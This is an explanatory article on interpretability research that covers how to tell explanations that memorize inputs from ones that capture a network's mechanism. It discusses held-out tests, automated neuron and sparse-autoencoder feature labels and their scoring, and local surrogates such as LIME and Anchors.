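# Telling explanations that memorize inputs from explanations that capture mechanisms

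## What does it mean for an explanation to memorize its inputs?

Training a neural network adjusts a large set of numbers, called its weights, until its outputs match a set of examples. This doesn't show how the finished weights produce those outputs, and interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out. Researchers take a trained network, the *target network*, and look for an *explanation*, which is a simpler account that yields predictions about it. The target network's *mechanism* is the series of steps by which it actually turns an input into an output.

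Researchers build an explanation by running the target network on some inputs, the *discovery set*, and looking for a pattern in what it does. The result can be a *memorizing explanation*, which stores answers for particular inputs, whereas the network computes them by a general rule. It matches the network perfectly on the discovery set but can't be used to predict what the network does on any other input. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn that validating an explanation only on the kind of data that produced it can create an illusion of understanding. The obvious precaution is to keep some inputs out of the discovery set and test the explanation on these *held-out inputs*.

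### Forms of explanation

A network is made of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using the weights, applies a simple non-linear step and passes on a new list. These numbers, called *activations*, change with the input. Each position in the list is a unit, or neuron. Sometimes a unit, or a direction that mixes many units in fixed proportions, takes high values exactly when the input has some property. Researchers then treat it as a *feature* that represents the property.

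The simplest explanation is a verbal label on a feature, such as "active when the sum ends in 5". A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from the activations. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components and connections, together with the claim that this subset produces one behaviour. Researchers can also train a simplified copy of part of the network, which is easier to read and reproduces the numbers that part computes. The most ambitious explanation pairs an algorithm, such as "add the digits, then drop the tens", with an *alignment map*, a function that translates the network's internal state into the algorithm's variables.

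*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats all of these explanations as surrogate models fitted to finite data. A researcher defines each one by choosing which questions about the network it should answer, which class of explanations to consider, and how to measure error. *Faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation matches the network, therefore means little unless one specifies whether it compares outputs or internal steps.

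Reading a property from a network's activations shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it, as Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. To test whether the network uses it, researchers have to change the activations. *Ablation* removes a component's signal, or replaces it with zero, an average or a value from another input. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on one input while setting part of its internal state to the value it takes on another. For example, in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for such methods, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe running a language model on "Paris is in the continent of" with the supposed continent feature swapped in from a sentence about Tokyo. If it is a continent feature, the answer becomes Asia, while "People in Paris speak" still leads to French after the same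 swap. Hu and colleagues caution that later components can partly compensate for an ablated one, and that a single effect often fits several accounts of what the component does.

### A table and a rule

Suppose a small network receives two digits and returns the last digit of their sum, so 3 and 4 give 7, and 8 and 5 give 3. There are 100 possible inputs. An analyst runs the network on 60 of them and writes two explanations. One is a table with 60 rows, each pairing an input with the observed answer. The other is a rule, which is to add the two digits and keep the last digit of the sum.

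On the 60 inputs both score 100%. On the other 40 the rule scores 100% again, while the table has no row to consult. A blind guess among ten digits is right one time in ten, so the table gets about 4 of the 40. Far fewer held-out inputs would have separated the two, since blind guesses match the network on five unseen inputs in a row only once in 100,000 tries. (The guesses do have to be blind. Someone who fills in 7+3 from the row for 3+7 has brought in a rule, that order does not matter, and will deservedly beat 10%.)

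Now change the network. Suppose its training examples contained five mistakes and it has stored them: it returns 5 for 3+8, for instance, and follows the rule on the other 95 inputs. The true explanation is then the rule plus a five-entry table. Say three of the five exceptions fall in the discovery set and two outside it. The candidates agree with the network on this many inputs:

| Explanation | Discovery set (60) | Held-out inputs (40) |
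| --- | --- | --- |
| Table of the 60 observed answers | 60 | about 4 |
| Rule alone | 57 | 38 |
| Rule plus the three visible exceptions | 60 | 38 |
| Rule plus all five exceptions | 60 | 40 |

The score measures agreement with the network, even when the network is wrong, so the bare rule loses points when its answer is correct and the network's isn't. Nobody could write the explanation in the last row from the 60 inputs alone, because they contain no evidence of the other two mistakes. An analyst can therefore reasonably expect to match the network on at most 38 of the 40 held-out inputs. The missing 5% is due to what the network memorized, not to a flaw in the explanation.

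"Memorize" has two meanings here. A network memorizes when it stores answers to individual training inputs, and an explanation memorizes when it stores answers that the network computes. The five-entry table belongs in the true explanation because the network contains those entries, whereas the 60-row table corresponds to nothing inside the network. An explanation can memorize even when the network does not. In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) built a simplified copy of a network, and the copy stored a data point that the original did not.

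### Networks that hold both

It is easy to train a network that learns both a rule and a list of exceptions. *To grok or not to grok* (Doshi, Das and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on modular addition with some training examples deliberately mislabelled. Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, which is ten in the digit task. With 35% of the labels wrong, a network reproduced the wrong answers it had seen in training and still got nearly every unseen sum right.

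The rule was stored in neurons whose weights rise and fall like a wave across the possible inputs, which lets the network add. Let the angles A and B be proportional to the two numbers. A neuron that squares cos A + cos B produces, among other terms, 2 cos A cos B, which equals cos(A+B) + cos(A−B). The cos(A+B) term depends on the inputs only through their sum, and it wraps around as a remainder does. The output weights pick out the answer whose wave lines up with this term, and across many neurons the unwanted terms largely cancel. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the mislabelled examples fell and accuracy on unseen sums stayed high. Deleting the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect.

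They also trained networks on the same mixture with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. At suitable strengths of weight decay, these networks returned the correct sum even for the mislabelled examples. We therefore have to examine the network itself, not just its training data, to tell whether its explanation needs exceptions.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained a network with up to 80% wrong labels, and it answered unseen sums badly. But when they kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, the network got nearly all of those sums right. It had learned the rule, but the errors it had memorized were corrupting its answers. Sorting whole neurons into those that hold the rule and those that hold memorized labels worked less well, so the two are less cleanly separated in this network than the deletion experiments of Doshi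 and colleagues suggest. Explanations of this network are also hard to score, because "add and keep the remainder" predicts its outputs poorly but still describes a mechanism inside it.

Sometimes a memorized table is the mechanism. In the company's Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimates the rough size of the sum, and another looks up the fact that the sum of 6 and 9 ends in 5. They conclude that the model has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, which it uses to add longer ones. The model also uses the entry for 6 and 9 where no sum is written, such as in academic citations where a volume number ending in 6 and the journal's founding date together imply a year ending in 5. When the researchers swapped in the entry for 9 and 9, one predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

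The toy example has the same problem. If the digit network had stored all 100 correct answers, its outputs would match those of a network that adds. The rule would score 40 out of 40 on the held-out inputs but misdescribe the mechanism. Ablation could reveal the difference if removing one stored entry made one answer wrong and left the other 99 unchanged.

### Three kinds of test input

"Held-out" means only that the analyst kept an input out of the discovery set. How much an explanation's success on that input proves depends on how different the input is from those in the set.

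The test closest to the original inputs uses new samples of the same kind, like the 40 digit pairs left over from a random draw. It detects the memorization in the 60-row table but misses subtler storage. For example, an explanation could store a separate amount to add to the second digit for each possible first digit. Sixty random pairs include each first digit about six times, which is enough to fill in all ten amounts, so the explanation scores 100% on the remaining 40.

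To catch this kind of memorization, the analyst has to hold out some values while keeping the template the same, for example all ten inputs that begin with 7. The explanation has no stored amount for 7, so its accuracy on those ten inputs falls to chance, while the general rule still works as well as before. Huang and colleagues build this test into their benchmark. For each type of entity, such as the 3,552 cities, they put half the entities in the training portion and divide the rest between development and test, using the same sentence templates throughout. A second setting keeps the same cities and splits the templates instead, which comes somewhat closer to testing unfamiliar input.

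*Out-of-distribution* inputs differ from the discovery set in more than their values. They might, for example, use three-digit numbers instead of two-digit ones, or spell numbers out as words. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) used such inputs to test 270 small models that classify strings of parentheses. It examined each model's internals on familiar strings and predicted how the model would classify unfamiliar ones.

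An explanation's failure on a new kind of input is harder to interpret than its failure on a new sample of the same kind. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs that leaves the relation between input and answer unchanged. If the "answer" is whatever a trained network outputs, that relation always stays the same because the weights are fixed. But the network may well use different steps to process the new inputs. For example, a digit network given three digits might ignore the third, and the rule for two digits would still be true. Biderman and colleagues therefore recommend controlled shifts, which preserve the proposed mechanism but break the shortcuts that could have imitated it.

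### Overfitting and accommodation

In statistics, a model *overfits* when it matches the accidents of its sample along with the pattern, and so does worse on new data. In the digit example, the accidents are the stored mistakes. Suppose two of the visible exceptions are 3+8 and 3+9, both answered with 5, and the analyst adds a clause saying that a 3 followed by 7 or more gives 5. With the third exception listed separately, the amended rule fits all 60 inputs, but it predicts 5 for the held-out 3+7, where the network returns 0.

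One defence is to charge for flexibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) gives the version due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, who estimated a model's accuracy on new data as

log Pr(data | best-fitting version of the model) − k,

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Applied loosely to the original digit network, the first term is zero for both explanations, since each gives the observed answers probability 1. The table then pays for 60 adjustable entries and the rule for none. (Description length, which counts the bits it takes to state an explanation and whatever it leaves unexplained, makes a similar charge.) *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same worry to interpretability: the larger and more complex the class of candidate explanations, the likelier it is that a spurious one fits.

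Philosophers of science approach the problem through the history of the hypothesis. *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* (Dellsén, 2025) defines a hypothesis as *accommodating* data if its author designed it to fit them, and as *predicting* data if it fits them without such design. A hypothesis can therefore predict data that were collected before it was proposed. Many credit Einstein with predicting the anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers already knew about, because it seemingly played no part in constructing his theory. By the same standard, a network's outputs can be recorded long before an explanation is written and still test it by prediction. But an analyst who checks the explanation's held-out score, revises the explanation and checks again has started to accommodate the held-out data.

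The philosopher Patrick Maher used a thought experiment to show how an explanation's history can matter even when its content is the same. One person watches 99 coin flips, recites them back and adds a guess for the hundredth. Another person calls all 100 in advance and gets the first 99 right. Most people trust only the second person on the last flip, since the chance of getting 99 calls right by luck is about one in 6 × 10²⁹. Marc Lange replied with a variation in which the flips strictly alternate between tails and heads. Both people then seem equally credible, although the first still only accommodated the data. Lange argued that accommodation tends to produce arbitrary conjunctions, which are lists where confirming one item doesn't support the next. The 60-row table is such a list, because checking its entry for 3+4 gives no reason to trust its entry for 8+5.

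Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodation is defective only when the method used fails to guard against overfitting. In their example, two scientists have the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory on part of it and predicts the rest, while Annie Accommodator builds hers on all of it. If both arrive at the same theory, Penny's success adds no support for it. But for an outsider who cannot see the theories or how they were built, her success can be evidence that she did not overfit. The point carries over well to networks. The digit rule is no worse for being derived from all 100 inputs instead of 60, and anyone can read it and see that it is general. A simplified copy with millions of weights cannot be checked by reading it, so the case that it is general has to rest much more on its held-out score.

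Prediction also has a weakness. Dellsén points out that data collected before a hypothesis was formed cannot have been doctored to suit it. Test prompts that researchers write after settling on an explanation lack that protection, and even honest researchers can choose prompts on which the explanation happens to work.

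## Do labels for neurons and features hold on text they were not written from?

Researchers now produce labels for neurons and features by the million. They run a language model over a large body of text and record how strongly each neuron or feature activates at each token, which is a word or part of one. Then a person or a second language model writes a label describing what the passages with the strongest activations have in common.

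Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a typical way to automate labelling. They record activations over 10 million tokens and prepare 40 passages of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. They give these to the language model Llama 3.1 70B, which returns a short description. Labelling a million features this way costs about $200.

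The label is written from the passages in the prompt, which are its discovery set. If these are only the passages with the highest activations, they are unrepresentative, because the neuron responds more weakly or not at all to nearly all other text. A label that fits them perfectly can therefore be wrong for all other text.

### One neuron, three meanings

An early failure of this kind involved BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) took sentences from four datasets and looked at the ten from each that most strongly activated a given neuron in the final layer. For neuron 221, the top questions from the website Quora asked what various songs mean. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates and described events such as a 1940 air battle. Those from novels described people taking out objects,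 such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Each of these datasets alone would have suggested a different, convincing label.

Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. Two annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most or a random sample. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random ones. But a neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four datasets. Random directions in BERT's activation space also produced patterns in 82% of sets.

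Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the datasets. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's activations which dataset a sentence came from, so each dataset fills its own region of the activation space and has its own extremes. BERT also places similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest out in any direction are therefore likely to be close together and similar, whether or not the direction means anything. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns, since one found 27 patterns in 30 directions and another found 30 in 52.

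BERT does have some directions that keep their meaning across datasets, though. The researchers sorted each dataset's sentences into five groups by how strongly they activated a neuron, and checked whether a given token became steadily more or less frequent from group to group. Chance would produce such a trend in one dataset for 1.7% of neuron–token pairs. The trend appeared for 23% to 30% of pairs in each dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would give for four datasets at once, although the consistent directions can't be identified from one dataset's top examples.

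Drawing examples from several datasets guards against labels that fit only one. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each neuron's examples came from at least two of them. Using only top examples still leaves out the neuron's weaker activations.

Including a feature's weaker activations can change its label. Paulo and colleagues labelled one feature using only the passages that activated it most strongly, and the label described buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. When they sampled passages from the feature's whole range of activations, the label also covered "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The broader label predicted which passages would activate the feature with 93% accuracy, and the narrow one with 74%. The wider sample gave better labels on average, but not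 for every feature. For one that responds to food and leftovers, it led to a vague label about prepositions and articles that scored 54%, while the label from the top passages scored 89%.

### Scoring a label on held-out text

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced a way to score labels automatically. They had GPT-4 write a label for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. For scoring, GPT-4 saw only the label and some text, and had to *simulate* the neuron by predicting its activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

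r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √( Σ(a − ā)² × Σ(s − s̄)² )

The bars stand for averages over all tokens. The score r is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. Scale doesn't matter, so doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged.

Over 1,000 labels scored 0.8 or more, but the vast majority scored poorly. OpenAI's announcement of the same title warned that even high-scoring labels might do very badly on out-of-distribution text, because they describe a correlation rather than the mechanism behind it.

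Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues proposed less demanding tests that turn the label into a yes-or-no classifier. In *detection*, a scoring model reads the label and a few passages and decides which passages activate the feature. In *fuzzing*, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label. Both tests include passages that do not activate the feature, and guessing gets half the answers right. The median label scored 0.74 on detection and 0.76 on fuzzing, while labels assigned at random scored 0.51 on both.

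A label can score well on one test and poorly on the other, which helps show what the label is missing. One feature's label, which described verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.9 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection, because it named the right kind of word but not the contexts in which the feature responds to it. All of these scores measure faithfulness to the activation, an internal value, and do not compare outputs.

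### Precision and recall

A single score also doesn't show whether a label is too broad, too narrow or both. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) therefore measured both precision and recall in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. *Precision* is the share of texts matching the label that activate the neuron. *Recall* is the share of texts activating the neuron that match the label.

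One of the neurons they tested had the label "days of the week". It activated on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also activated on "Philadelphia". Suppose an analyst tests such a neuron on 100 sentences and gets these (invented) counts:

| | Neuron active | Neuron silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sentence names a day | 16 | 9 |
| Sentence names no day | 16 | 59 |

Precision is 16/25 = 0.64, and recall is 16/32 = 0.50. The F1 score, the usual way to combine them, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.56 here. The label is correct on 75 of the 100 sentences, but always predicting that the neuron is silent would be correct on 68. If the neuron's ten strongest activations all fall among the 16 sentences in the top left cell, the label will look flawless to someone who wrote it from those ten.

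Huang and colleagues sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose GPT-4 labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. For each label, they had another language model write sentences that matched it, and they searched a large corpus for other text that activated the neuron. Mean precision was 0.64, mean recall 0.50 and mean F1 0.56. F1 was zero when they paired labels with random neurons, so the labels contained some information about their neurons. Among these 300 neurons, a higher simulation score didn't go with a higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1).

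A label can score above 0.8 in simulation and still often be wrong because the simulation score uses only ten passages, five with top activations and five random ones. For example, if a neuron activates only on "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001", the label's precision is 0.5 on a test that covers both years equally. The simulation score reveals this error only if at least one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in a thousand does, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the wrong label nearly always gets a perfect score.

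The audit was stricter than the original claim in one respect, because it counted any activation above zero. Bills and colleagues said only that a label scoring 0.8 accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activations. So the labels may describe the strongest activations better than these averages suggest. That helps little if someone wants to use a label to monitor a model on ordinary text, where most activations are weaker.

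Huang and colleagues also tested the labels with interchange interventions. If a group of neurons carries the year, replacing their values with those from a prompt about 2000 should make GPT-2 XL complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2001 instead of 2024. The researchers set up similar tasks for numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, and chose the neurons by their GPT-4 labels. On most tasks, the swap worked about as often as it did with randomly chosen neurons. It worked much more often with neurons chosen because their activations tracked the relevant tokens, so the information was present in the neurons. But the researchers found no single neuron whose value alone changed the answer on any task.

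Labels can also miss what a feature does because they describe the text that activates it instead of its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the texts that activate it have no simple description. They therefore wrote labels for features' effects on the output and scored these labels by intervention. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to score slightly better by this method.

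### Sparse autoencoders and absorbed features

Many neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of text, which makes any short label wrong. Researchers therefore often label features from a *sparse autoencoder* instead. This is a small network that they train on the target network's activations. Its encoder converts a list of activations a into a much longer list of features f, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from f:

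f = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

The W and b terms are learned weights, and σ typically replaces negative values with zero. Training penalizes the difference between â and a. It also either adds a penalty on the size of the entries in f or caps the number of entries that can be non-zero. The largest autoencoders that Paulo and colleagues labelled have over 100,000 features, with fewer than 60 active at a time, and their labels score well above those of neurons. (Autoencoders that researchers trained on random networks have also earned high scores, which complicates the comparison.)

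The penalty can also cause a feature to miss inputs that fit its label. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 2B and found a feature that seemed to mean "starts with S". It identified such words with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short", which the model could spell correctly. A different feature, which responds to forms of "short", was active instead. When the researchers ablated that feature, the model's preference for the correct first letter dropped sharply. The effect disappeared when they removed the "starts with S" direction from the feature before ablating it, which shows that the "short" feature had absorbed the information about the first letter.

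Training favours this because it lowers the penalty on feature values without making the reconstruction worse. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. If each direction has its own feature, both features take the value 1, and the penalty on their sum is 2. A single feature pointing along the combined direction reconstructs the same activation with a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested.

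Absorption is a kind of memorization in the explanation. The target network treats "short" like any other word that begins with S, so this exception exists only in the autoencoder, unlike the digit network's five stored mistakes. Nobody would notice the exception from the feature's top examples, because those examples contain only words on which the feature works.

The feature's recall also depends on the text. Suppose "short" is the only word the feature misses, and that it makes up 1 in 100 occurrences of S-words in general text. Recall is then 99%. In articles about short selling, "short" might make up 40 in 100, and recall would fall to 60% although neither the network nor the feature had changed. This is a reason to be wary of probes that rely on a few such features when the data shift. Even on held-out words of the same kind, no autoencoder's best single feature matched an ordinary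 probe with access to all the activations. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) note in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* that autoencoders do not consistently beat simpler baselines on practical tasks, citing work by Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues on probes that use autoencoder features.

### Different seeds, different features

A label can also be correct about a feature that another training run would not have found. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with its closest partner in the other, and counted the pair as shared if the two features pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in both the encoder and the decoder. The two autoencoders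 shared 42% of their features for a small model, Pythia 160M, and 30% for Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were larger. Even across nine autoencoders for Pythia, about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Features shared by both autoencoders had better labels on average, but some unshared ones also scored well. One unshared feature, labeled as abbreviated country names in United States Supreme Court citations, scored 0.87 on detection, although its closest match in the other autoencoder was nearly unrelated. A high score on held-out text therefore doesn't establish that the network computes with that feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Older autoencoders that penalize the size of feature activations agreed more across seeds than those that cap the number of active features,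 and longer training also increased agreement.

The choice of text can also leave many features inactive without making the labels of the others much worse. When Paulo and colleagues ran a Gemma 2 9B autoencoder with 131,000 features on 256-token passages from a web corpus, 15% of the features never activated. On the Pile, which is closer to the autoencoder's training data, only 1% never activated. Passage length explains part of the difference, since the figure for the web corpus fell to 5% with longer passages. The features that did activate had labels of about the same quality on both corpora, with median detection scores of 0.74 and 0.76.

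Training data can also determine what a feature represents. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together in the data, reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate them. If every French sentence in the training text came from parliamentary records, an autoencoder might learn a single feature for both French and parliamentary language. The labels "French" and "parliament" would then predict its activations equally well until they were tested on other text, such as a French novel.

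### Where scores stand in 2026

Average scores for labels are now moderate and fairly steady across different kinds of text. Van der Ben and colleagues scored labels for about 250 features of Pythia 160M on web text, Wikipedia, computer code and the Pile. Mean detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance, and mean simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71.

The scores of individual features are much less steady. The researchers calculated what share of the variation in scores comes from lasting differences between features, with 1 meaning that each feature always gets the same score. When they changed only the activating examples drawn from the same corpus, this share was 0.18 for detection and about zero for simulation. The ten best-labelled features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another no more than expected by chance. Features specific to Wikipedia or to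 code may deserve different scores on the two, but that can't explain differences between random draws from the same corpus. Reporting the average score of a thousand labels is therefore more reliable than picking out the ten best and building on them.

They call detection the most stable test and fuzzing unreliable, since fuzzing scores changed a lot when they reworded a label without changing its meaning. This seems to conflict with Paulo and colleagues, who earlier found that fuzzing agrees best with human ratings. Both results can hold if fuzzing scores are noisy for any one feature but still track label quality across many features.

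Scoring models may not need the label at all. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing runs on Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts features and their labels. The site's software places more marks in passages where the feature is inactive than in passages where it is active (an average of 3.6 versus 1.9 for GPT-2 small). A rule that is given the number of marks that inactive passages carry, and uses neither the label nor the text, reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969. The language models that read the labels reached 0.838. Chen found no sign that these models counted marks, although one of the two was less likely to accept an active passage whose middle token was unmarked. Whether or not the marks influenced them, a score of 0.84 is weak evidence for a label, because counting marks alone scores higher.

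Simulation on the site's stored passages has a similar flaw. The software cuts most of them so that the strongest activation falls on the middle token, and a rule that always predicts activation there gets a correlation of 0.73. To remove this cue, Chen cut passages from natural text at random points and had a commercial model simulate 49 features. The mean correlation was 0.33 with the real labels and 0.01 with labels shuffled among features. This is probably the cleanest recent evidence that labels hold on text they were not written from. The effect is modest, since a correlation of 0.33 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in activations.

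Even a label that predicts well may fit many other features equally well. In *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, McCann (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features that human experts had labelled. The label "plural nouns" applied to 101 features across 18 layers, and 82% of features shared their label with at least one other. Many of these features concern grammar, so the overlap may be smaller in a random sample, and some features in different layers may pass the same information along. Still, the experts' notes include differences that the labels omit. For example, one "plural nouns" feature activates in algebra and another in several languages. McCann proposes testing a label on pairs of passages, where one activates the feature and the other activates only a similar feature. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 0.5.

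Some researchers already use a version of this test. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) writes labels from one set of articles and scores them on another, with two language models testing each other's labels. For each feature, the test includes up to 50 passages where that feature is inactive but a similar one is active. These choices make it hard for a label to score well if it is vague or only repeats its examples. But if both sets of articles come from the same collection, the labels are tested on the same kind of text they were written from, and a label about songs could still score well for a neuron like BERT's number 221.

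## Does the explanation of one answer tell you about the next?

Labels describe what a feature responds to across many passages. Many other explanations concern a single answer, such as why a model called one review positive or rejected one loan application. They may be a simple model fitted around that input, a rule, a set of highlighted words or pixels, or the reasons a language model gives for its own answer. The discovery set is then one input, perhaps with some altered copies. But a bank also wants to know how its model will treat the next applicant, so it needs an explanation that also applies to other cases.

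Researchers often build such explanations from inputs and outputs alone. Faithfulness then means matching outputs, and even a perfect match leaves the mechanism open.

### A simple model fitted around one input

A *local surrogate* is a simple model that imitates the target network near one input. The best-known method for building one is LIME (Ribeiro et al., 2016). A researcher makes many altered copies of the input, for instance by deleting words from a review, and records the network's output for each. LIME then fits a weighted sum of input properties to those outputs, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weights are the explanation. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) describe a classifier that rated "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. LIME gave "funny" and "moment" positive weights and "sucks" a weight of −0.23.

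An explanation that fits a network well near one input can be wrong at another. Suppose a network multiplies two numbers, x and y, and we want to explain its output of 3 for x = 1 and y = 3. Close to that input, the best weighted sum is 3x + y − 3. For x = 1.1 and y = 3.1, it gives 3.40 and the network gives 3.41. For x = 3 and y = −3, it gives 3 and the network gives −9. The weighted sum also implies that raising x always raises the output, but raising x lowers the network's output when y is negative.

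Testing the surrogate on fresh copies of the original input wouldn't reveal any of this, because it is almost perfectly accurate on those copies. A surrogate for any other smooth function with the same value and slopes at that input would be too.

With too few copies, the fit isn't reliable even locally. Tan (2023), in *The Generalizability of Explanations*, divided images of handwritten digits into 50 regions and ran LIME with different numbers of altered copies. Tan then trained a second network to predict the explanations and tested it on held-out images. With 10 copies per image, the predicted and actual top quarter of pixels overlapped by 26%, and chance would give 25%. With 100 copies the overlap was 64%. Ten measurements can't determine 50 weights, so an explanation built from them depends heavily on which copies the researcher happened to draw. (Predictability alone proves little,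 as Tan notes, since a method that highlighted the same pixels in every image would be perfectly predictable.)

### Rules that state their own range

LIME doesn't indicate how far its weights apply. In 2018 Ribeiro and colleagues proposed Anchors, which instead produces a rule, a set of conditions under which the network very probably gives the same answer. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma and Gupta, 2021) defines two measures for such a rule. *Coverage* is the share of all inputs that satisfy the rule's conditions. *Precision*, as for labels, is the share of those inputs on which the network does what the rule predicts.

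Suppose a network predicts whether each of 1,000 loan applicants will repay. It predicts that one of them, Ana, will repay, and the explanation offered is the rule "income above $60,000 and no missed payments". If 200 applicants meet both conditions and the network predicts repayment for 190 of them, the rule's coverage is 200/1,000 = 0.20 and its precision is 190/200 = 0.95. Adding a third condition, five years in the same job, might leave 40 applicants, all of whom the network predicts will repay. Precision rises to 1.00, but coverage falls to 0.04, and the rule makes no prediction about the other 960 applicants. A rule that listed every detail of Ana's application would have perfect precision but cover only Ana, like one row of a memorized table.

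Coverage and precision also depend on the inputs used to measure them. Verma and Gupta imagine a dataset with two Californians, aged 27 and 31, who a model predicts will repay, and two Texans, aged 21 and 22, who it predicts will default. The rules "over 25 means repay" and "Californian means repay" each have a coverage of 0.5 and a precision of 1. As with the labels "French" and "parliament", separating these rules takes a different kind of input, such as a 40-year-old Texan.

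To see how often this matters, Verma and Gupta broke the correlations in ten real datasets by drawing each property independently. They measured how often a set of 20 rules gave the model's answer, counting an input that no rule covered as a miss. On a dataset of Wi-Fi signal strengths, rules from Anchors matched the model on 93% of ordinary samples and 45% of the recombined ones. Rules from Verma and Gupta's own method fell from 95% to 64%. The models they explained were collections of decision trees, not neural networks, but the methods they compared don't use the model's internals.

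One of the ten datasets, which describes cars, works as a control because it contains every combination of their properties once and so has no correlations to break. Four of the five rule-finding methods kept their scores on it. Anchors did not, which suggests that broken correlations are not the only cause of its losses on the other datasets.

Verma and Gupta partly fixed this by adding recombined inputs, with the model's answers, to the discovery set. On a mushroom dataset, this raised Anchors' score on inputs with independently drawn properties from 49% to 81%, although such inputs were then no longer of a new kind.

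### Do readers predict the model better?

Precision and coverage apply only to rules. A more general test is *simulatability*, how well a person can predict a model's outputs on new inputs. If an explanation conveys how the model works, people who have read it should predict better than people who haven't.

Hase and Bansal tested this with 32 students, who gave 2,166 answers about two classifiers. One classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The students worked with one of five kinds of explanation: LIME, Anchors, similar past cases ("prototypes"), step-by-step edits that flip the answer ("decision boundary"), or a combination of these.

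In the *forward* test, a student studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers for new inputs, then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. In the *counterfactual* test, the student saw an input with the model's answer and predicted the answer for an edited version, first without and then with an explanation of the original. Both tests thus compared each student's predictions before and after seeing explanations, which never covered the inputs to be predicted. The model got half of the forward test's inputs wrong, so a student who always gave the correct answer would have scored 50%.

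Before seeing explanations, students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on census records. The table shows the change in accuracy after they saw explanations, in percentage points. The first two columns divide the same answers differently from the last two.

| Explanation | Reviews | Census records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
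| Anchors | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

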